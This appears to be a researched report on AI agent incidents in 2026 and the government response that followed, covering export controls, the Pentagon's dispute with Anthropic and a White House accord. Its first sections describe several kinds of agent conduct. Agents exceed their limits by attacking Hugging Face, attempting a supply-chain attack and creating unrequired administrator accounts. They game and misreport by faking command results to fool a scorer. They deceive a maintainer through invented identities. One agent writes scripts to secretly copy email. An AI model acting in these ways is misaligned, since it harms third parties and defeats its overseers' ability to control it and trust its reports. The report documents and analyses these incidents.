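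OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' written reasoning and concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flag. They therefore looked for a way to make a false success look genuine, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help.

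The agents were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags on the first day and passed.

Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Their conclusion is also more worrying for anyone supervising such systems, because an agent trying to fool its examiner, rather than just find an answer, has a reason to tamper with the records too. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. Every case they found was a small experiment whose stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

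The agents also divided the work among themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something about the scorer. No person had asked for any of this, although OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official channel.

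Wijk and colleagues spent six days investigating at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. The records were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described some malicious behaviour too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The main events are fairly well established because OpenAI's account agrees with them, but the counts of agents and the finding about motive come only from this investigation.

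### Other incidents in 2026

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentions incidents at Anthropic and in Australia. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular, a security company. The description of OpenAI's September incident comes from a lawsuit California's attorney general filed on 16 November, and no court has yet tested it. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs, which said it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

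| Incident | Task | Error in the set-up | Harm | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | Hacking exercises | A test environment run by another company was connected to the internet by mistake | Claude models got into the systems of three organisations | Anthropic |
| Irregular's test of an OpenAI model, disclosed by August | Attack a fictional target | The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and the target's name was also a real web address | The model broke into a real website | OpenAI |
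| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Unclear | Unclear | An OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Unspecified exercise for an internal model | The sandbox failed and nothing stopped the run automatically | The agent used an outside chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes |
| Trajectory Labs experiment, October | Get the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist | The agents could reach a live website and had orders never to give up | About 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI and sought administrator passwords | Epoch AI |

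Irregular's test is the clearest example of human error. The model attacked a real website that had the right name, treating it as part of the exercise, so it arguably followed its instructions.

Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task to see what they would do. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of Epoch AI's website, some agents noticed the substitution, found the real server and went back to it. They also posed as staff. Epoch AI couldn't confirm which model the agents were using, so the incident is weak evidence about Google's model.

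An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to blame on a difficult task or a faulty sandbox. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but wasn't sure.

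Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made 27 of them public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. These figures measure different things. An "episode" may be a model looking at a file it didn't need, and a lost-control incident needn't involve a successful attack. Calculating a rate from either figure would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

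### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own accident less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, using seven models. AISI let the agents use the open internet, mainly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. The prompt identified the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as out of scope. But as OpenAI points out in its account, nobody told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet.

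Agents took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events.

That agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. It chose an open-source project and researched the volunteers who maintained it. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour.

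A fault in some of the prompts made it seem that the exercise had no legitimate solution. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies were more like moves in a game than attempts to deceive a real person.

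The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to show off the developers' models. That suspicion is reasonable when a company announces how dangerous its product is, but less convincing about AISI, which sells no AI and had to admit that its monitoring was inadequate.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI ran its next study in a simulation, so the agents could not reach real targets. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September, again with the filters off. The agents received a summary of earlier failed attempts at their task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Some then proposed attacking third-party software that was not part of the exercise.

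Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. As in July, its methods included using fake identities to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to limit the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still carried out complete attacks "occasionally", according to Help Net Security. The 29.2 percent figure predates that change, so it doesn't measure how often Astra defied an explicit limit.

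Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which is an improvement on the older models, which never did. But asking only helps if somebody reads the request. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

A model completes an attack only if it leaves its task and has the skill to carry the attack out. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it kept to its task more reliably or because it was less capable. Astra is much better at hacking, so part of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent may reflect skill. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since the model might attack freely because nobody would get hurt, or hold back because it might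 be under test.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in ordinary browsing and office work. Both sets of results may be accurate, because they measure behaviour in different situations. A developer can train a model to stay within limits in situations the developer has anticipated, while an outside tester looks for others. OpenAI's office tests are more relevant to a customer who wants a model to sort invoices, and AISI's to one who plans to let it work for days on a hard security problem.

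### Negligence with a tool

If AI is a tool, these incidents are industrial accidents. People gave powerful software a goal and access to other systems, contained it poorly, and then failed to monitor it. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer who blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering, wrote before much of the evidence was public. Later reports support her on several points.

In May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, and the alarm of 27 June led staff to the agents' improvised board. The company still restarted the tests on 7 July, with new restrictions that lasted about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Because it restarted the tests after these warnings, OpenAI would have little excuse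 for blaming the agents.

The set-up also explains much about which agents misbehaved. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)). Ordinary instructions also matter a great deal. When OpenAI reran the test with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use, attacks on out-of-scope systems fell to less than a hundredth of their previous rate. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from it, but a drop that large is probably real.

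In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that the incident wasn't solely a failure of AI, because the infrastructure left open routes that the instructions had forbidden. Forescout sells network security and has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is correct for the cases in which a test meant to be sealed was connected to the internet.

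But a faulty enclosure should affect every model placed in it. AISI's July runs allow a rough comparison, because all seven models had open internet access and no filters. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The numbers are small, and some models may have received more of the faulty prompts than others. The weaker models may also have lacked the skill to do anything AISI would have counted. Even so, the results suggest that going out of scope depends on the model as well as the set-up.

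### Choices that nobody made

People who see AI as an autonomous agent point to the choices the agents made themselves. Nobody at OpenAI selected Hugging Face as a target, and nobody at AISI told an agent to invent a group of people and deceive a volunteer. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that training can teach a system the wrong goal.

OpenAI found similar behaviour when it reviewed its own training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received full marks. OpenAI had meant to reward finishing the task, but it had also rewarded breaking in. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents learned to leave each other notes in a similar way.

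This history explains facts that the faulty sandbox doesn't, such as why agents looked for a way out and why they helped strangers on the board. It also fits the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain more access, because access is useful for so many things. During the cleanup in July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's own systems, though no hacking task required them.

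Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook definition of autonomy, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her personal view was that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot".

The agents' actions also fell well short of the worst this view predicts. They were trying to get a good score on a test, and they seem to have chosen Hugging Face because they expected it to help. One of the main organisers on the board, which used the name PHASEONE, lost interest in the attack after other agents found no link between Hugging Face's machines and its own task, whereas a system that sought power for its own sake would have had reason to stay.

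The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent for failing to contain a product that acts on its own. But they require different fixes. If the problem was only weak containment, better sandboxes and faster alarms will solve it. If training also taught the models to break rules, a better sandbox will contain the behaviour only until a more capable model finds another gap, so developers must also change what they reward in training. OpenAI's plan includes both kinds of fix.

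### Why neither explanation needs hostile intent

Negligence is a failure to take care, so it doesn't require an intent to harm. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agent view doesn't depend on malice either, because an AI can break into a system for a harmless purpose, such as passing a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

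Wijk and colleagues found that agents had recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, although Fortune had written a month earlier that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they had a general tendency to help their peers. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's knowledge of the rules to make it follow them. The victim has to replace the same passwords whether or not the intruder was malicious.

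### Pauses in training and release

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. It also paused a much larger training run. It restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements but held back some smaller experiments. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

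The incident of 20 September tested the new precautions. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to them. In September, according to California, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people intervened.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. It also suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Punto Informatico attributes to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. Both decisions slowed OpenAI down in a close race, which suggests that it didn't regard the incidents as a publicity stunt.

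Delaying a product release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model behind most of that attack was never meant for sale. The danger arose inside the laboratory during training and testing, so pausing that work addresses it more directly. But a developer needs to run tests to find out whether its fixes work, and it can't do that during a complete pause.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra around mid-November, with stricter safeguards on the riskier kinds of hacking help.

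## 2026: how governments began to control AI models

OpenAI itself decided when to stop training after the incidents of July and September, and when to resume. By then the US government had begun to make some such decisions for AI companies. In January it wanted its armed forces to adopt AI as fast as possible, in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and in December it agreed on dates by which six companies would start checking their own systems.

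| Date in 2026 | US measure | View behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum | Mostly tool: armies gain by adopting AI widely | An order inside the department |
| 3 March | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic | Tool: software should do any lawful thing its user asks | Binding, though courts disagree |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Weapon, for cyberattack only | Voluntary for companies |
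| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weapon | Binding, with criminal penalties |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Weapon | A request |
| Early August | Framework for covered frontier models | Probably weapon, but the text is secret | Officially voluntary |
| 29 September | White House accord | Agent | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Weapon and agent | Coordinates agencies |
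| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Mostly agent | Voluntary |

The government used compulsion where it saw AI as a weapon or as a tool that refused its user's requests. For agents that acted without instructions, it relied on promises, although such agents caused most of that summer's incidents.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists its main measures, including seven "Pace-Setting Projects", more computing power and aggressive demands for data. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, wrote that the armed forces would have to redesign how they work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, according to AFCEA, a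 military communications association. Factory owners similarly learned to redesign their work around electric motors. Hegseth also called the change a race and wanted it at wartime speed, but Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity.

Anthropic already had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", which would have included autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 regulates but does not ban them. On 3 March, after Anthropic refused, Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk. His department then ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

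Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. One law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not meet that definition. The other law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The majority didn't doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

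The Pentagon applied the tool view strictly. A commander doesn't want a supplier deciding in advance which orders the software will refuse. This is a reasonable concern during a war, but the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk. The ruling may also have wide effects, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, which on the majority's reading counts as manipulating its own product.

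### A secret test and a 30-day preview

Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws led the White House to draft an order on reviewing models before release. It invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to pass on fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement and slow the country down against China. The president's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

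Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether its model reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
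3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government helps to choose those partners, so that operators of important systems can prepare.

The 30 days therefore run before the first partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. The May draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One critic of the draft pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, reviewers would have six models under review at any time with a 90-day limit, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

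Biden's order had used training compute to decide which companies must report. The new order relies on tests of what a model can do, which Heim and Koessler had recommended as the basis for safeguards. But its test is classified, so nobody outside the government can check it, and it covers only cyberattacks. It would miss a model that could design a pathogen but couldn't break into a computer. The test also measures what a model can do when asked, so it reveals little about whether the model would attack anyone without being asked.

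Other parts of the order fit the tool view. They direct agencies to repair their own systems, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience measures like these. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but said it creates a lasting system for government review. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used compulsion under other laws.

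### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.

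The letter is dated 12 June, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that day. Some sources date the controls to 13 June, possibly because it was already 13 June in much of Asia.

The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. An internet address suggests which country a person is in but not their nationality, so it could not distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. Even a check that caught 99 percent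 of foreign nationals would have let in 500,000 if 50 million had tried to use Fable 5, and each case could have been a violation of an order that threatened criminal penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the letter didn't cover. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but other laboratories could check it. Anthropic later reported that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

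Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Neither reason fits the order well. A rule aimed at foreign military intelligence need not stop a British nurse from using a chatbot. If anyone could get around the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreigner.

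Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offers an explanation that fits better: the administration had already asked Anthropic, without success, to hold the models back, so it used an export law to take them off the market for everyone. Transformer cites an Axios report in which an official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

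On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted its users. Governments treat weapons the same way, giving more weight to who owns them than to their safety features.

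Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, prompt reports of serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department had punished Anthropic in June because Fable 5 refused too little, three months after the Pentagon punished it because Claude refused too much. Both departments were claiming that the government should decide who may use the most powerful capabilities.

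### How a conversation can count as an export

American export law also covers disclosures to foreigners inside the country, which are called deemed exports. If a company in California shows a French engineer on a work visa the source code of a controlled product, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to disclosures to American citizens or permanent residents.

The Commerce Department can also tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. But those goods are physically shipped, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply the law to the mere use of a model.

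*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains the legal difficulty. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code, but a user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Under the department's 2016 rules, potential access to a technology isn't a release of it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

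The government's best counterargument relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can copy a model's abilities from enough of its answers, selling those answers may amount to releasing the technology. The essay rejects this comparison because of how export law treats software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

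The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers military intelligence users in certain countries. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure for the first provision and what facts supported using the second. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no review by other agencies had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the main legal question remains open.

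### When encryption was a munition

The United States had tried to keep software from foreigners before. Until late 1996, its Munitions List, which covers missiles and tanks, also covered most strong encryption, because the government feared that foreign states and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. The government treated even showing the software to a foreigner as an export. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued because he thought he would need a licence to teach encryption to foreign students.

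Companies therefore sold products with weaker encryption abroad. The export version of the Netscape browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys. A system testing 10 million keys a second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 30 hours. There are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys, too many for the same system to try in any practical amount of time. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days with his institute's idle computers.

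The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. The rules did not restrict printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Courts also began to treat source code as speech. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, but some of the weak methods survived in ordinary software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use them.

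This history suggests that controls on software hurt honest users more than determined adversaries, but the encryption controls failed chiefly because anyone with a copy could make more. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so one letter to one company made it unavailable worldwide in an evening. The government has never had that power over Pretty Good Privacy or open-weight models, which people can copy and run themselves.

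Encryption mostly protects its user, but a model such as Mythos 5 can find flaws for both defenders and attackers. The case for controlling such a model is therefore stronger, though controlling either technology does similar harm to defenders.

### A licence in practice

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 in late June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government switch off a competitor's product.

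In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but kept it secret. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework, the export controls and the treatment of GPT-5.6 amount to a licence without a statute. Conner noted two months later that the text was still unpublished. Among other things, the public didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies could still share models with other governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

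The case for government control is that the people at risk from a model didn't choose to release it. A company weighs its sales against its own losses, but a hospital that loses its records bears most of the harm. Transformer's article condemned the June order but agreed that private companies shouldn't decide what risks everyone else must take. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open legal process. An emergency power also has to be fast. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 can do, a month of hearings would have given attackers a month to use it.

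That argument supports a temporary power with a review soon afterwards, but not secrecy about the rules. If the rules are secret, a company cannot tell whether its model will pass, and a court has little basis for judging the decision. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned before the June order that, without a settled procedure, the government would act through back channels and overreach when a threat arrived. The secrecy is also expensive for businesses. Fortune reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the government's apparent ability to turn off its models was a concern for those plans.

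Secret approvals could also serve political ends. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican Party, as a "trusted partner", use a new model before an election while making the Democrats wait. He also imagines a president who delays one company's model to help a rival his own family has invested in. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened.

Some people suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The two sides were hostile, but the administration made its request to OpenAI too, which had signed a Pentagon contract and wasn't fighting the government in court. The administration also asked Anthropic to hold back before using the law. The evidence is consistent with the government wanting to control both companies' models and being harsher with the one that refused, though it doesn't rule out that officials enjoyed treating Anthropic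 harshly.

The order also deprived defenders of a useful tool by interrupting the Project Glasswing partners' work with the newest Mythos model. The interruption may have done less harm than it seems, because developers were already finding flaws faster than they could repair them, though the loss is more serious when the model also helps to write repairs. Foreign defenders face a greater risk because the US government can cut them off again. The European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos just before Trump signed the June order, according to PPC Land (2026), but an American licence requirement could override such an agreement.

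### How long denial can last

The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. By that estimate, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026, and one as good as Mythos 5 is due between October 2026 and January 2027. Denying others access to these capabilities can work only until open-weight models match them.

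A delay helps only if defenders use it. Suppose an industry repairs half of its remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After four months 75 percent are safe, and after seven months 91 percent. If an industry of old water plants instead takes two years to repair half its systems, only 18 percent are safe after seven months. Denial therefore does the most for the industries that need it least, unless the government uses the time to help the slow ones. For this reason, the June order's support for rural hospitals and local utilities may matter more than its 30-day preview.

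If open-weight developers learn by querying the leading closed models, restricting those models will lengthen the seven-month lag before open-weight models catch up. If they mostly make their own discoveries, the lag will stay about the same, and a government that delays American models will only shorten the lead of the companies it regulates. Developers probably do both, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to their progress.

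Governments could also restrict access to the chips needed to run a leaked or open model for thousands of attacks at once. Companies can check, to some extent, who has the chips. The News International (2026) carried a report on 3 December that Nvidia had cut off a customer, Megaspeed, after it resisted inspections. But a criminal who wants to attack one hospital doesn't need a datacentre. Denying access can delay attackers of that kind by months, and perhaps delay a state that needs large-scale computing power for longer.

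### Promises about agents

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of new models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

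Amodei's order of steps reflects how much each company can do alone. Anthropic can admit evaluators without its rivals' consent, but if it alone trains models more slowly, it may lose customers to OpenAI. Both companies might prefer to slow down together but still race if neither trusts the other. The United States and China face the same problem. Critics can fairly say that a slowdown would also benefit the leading companies, because newcomers would find it harder to catch up. This is a reason for someone other than those companies to set the pace.

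Trump refused to slow the whole AI industry over the risk that its products might get out of control. He called the warnings a hoax, blamed them on "negative forces" and insisted that nobody could put a brake on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). His government had nevertheless held back two companies' models that summer. He was willing to delay a particular model that might help America's enemies.

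On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on what he now called "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. The companies agreed to let independent auditors examine whether their systems work as intended, and to try to ensure that those systems don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise addresses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face in July. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

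On 4 October, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of Clayton suggests that the president saw AI mainly as a matter of national security, although another of the group's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, runs the agency that protects consumers. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The first two areas fit mostly with the view of AI as a weapon, and the third with the view of AI as an agent.

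The Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group told companies that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders began building a system for reporting incidents. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Early reports would still be useful, because Hugging Face spent days in July without knowing who had attacked it, and a company that immediately reports its own stray agent could save a victim that time.

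On 3 December the group met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop them from getting into other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December, according to The News International.

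The auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company will hire its own auditor and write its own standards, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of standards. A company that finds its auditor too strict could look for another. The deadlines still make failure easier to see, since anyone can ask in February whether the committees met, but the accord contains no penalty for a company if they did not.

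### Europe, Illinois and China

The European Union has published its rules and can enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which is close to what Lutnick did in June. The company gets a chance to respond and can challenge a decision in court. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

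The EU's powers reflect more than one view of AI, because its idea of systemic risk includes misuse, loss of control and harm to society at large. They take longer to use than a letter that takes effect in 90 minutes, and they apply only in limited ways inside a laboratory. The AI Act mostly excludes research and testing on a model before a company puts it on the market, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's internal research model in July.

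Illinois law requires AI developers to undergo outside audits, so a company that skips one breaks the law rather than just damaging its reputation by breaking a promise, as it would under the White House accord. An audit can examine whether a company restricts what its agents can reach and whether anyone responds to its alarms. OpenAI's tests continued after an alarm on 27 June, which is the kind of failure an auditor could find.

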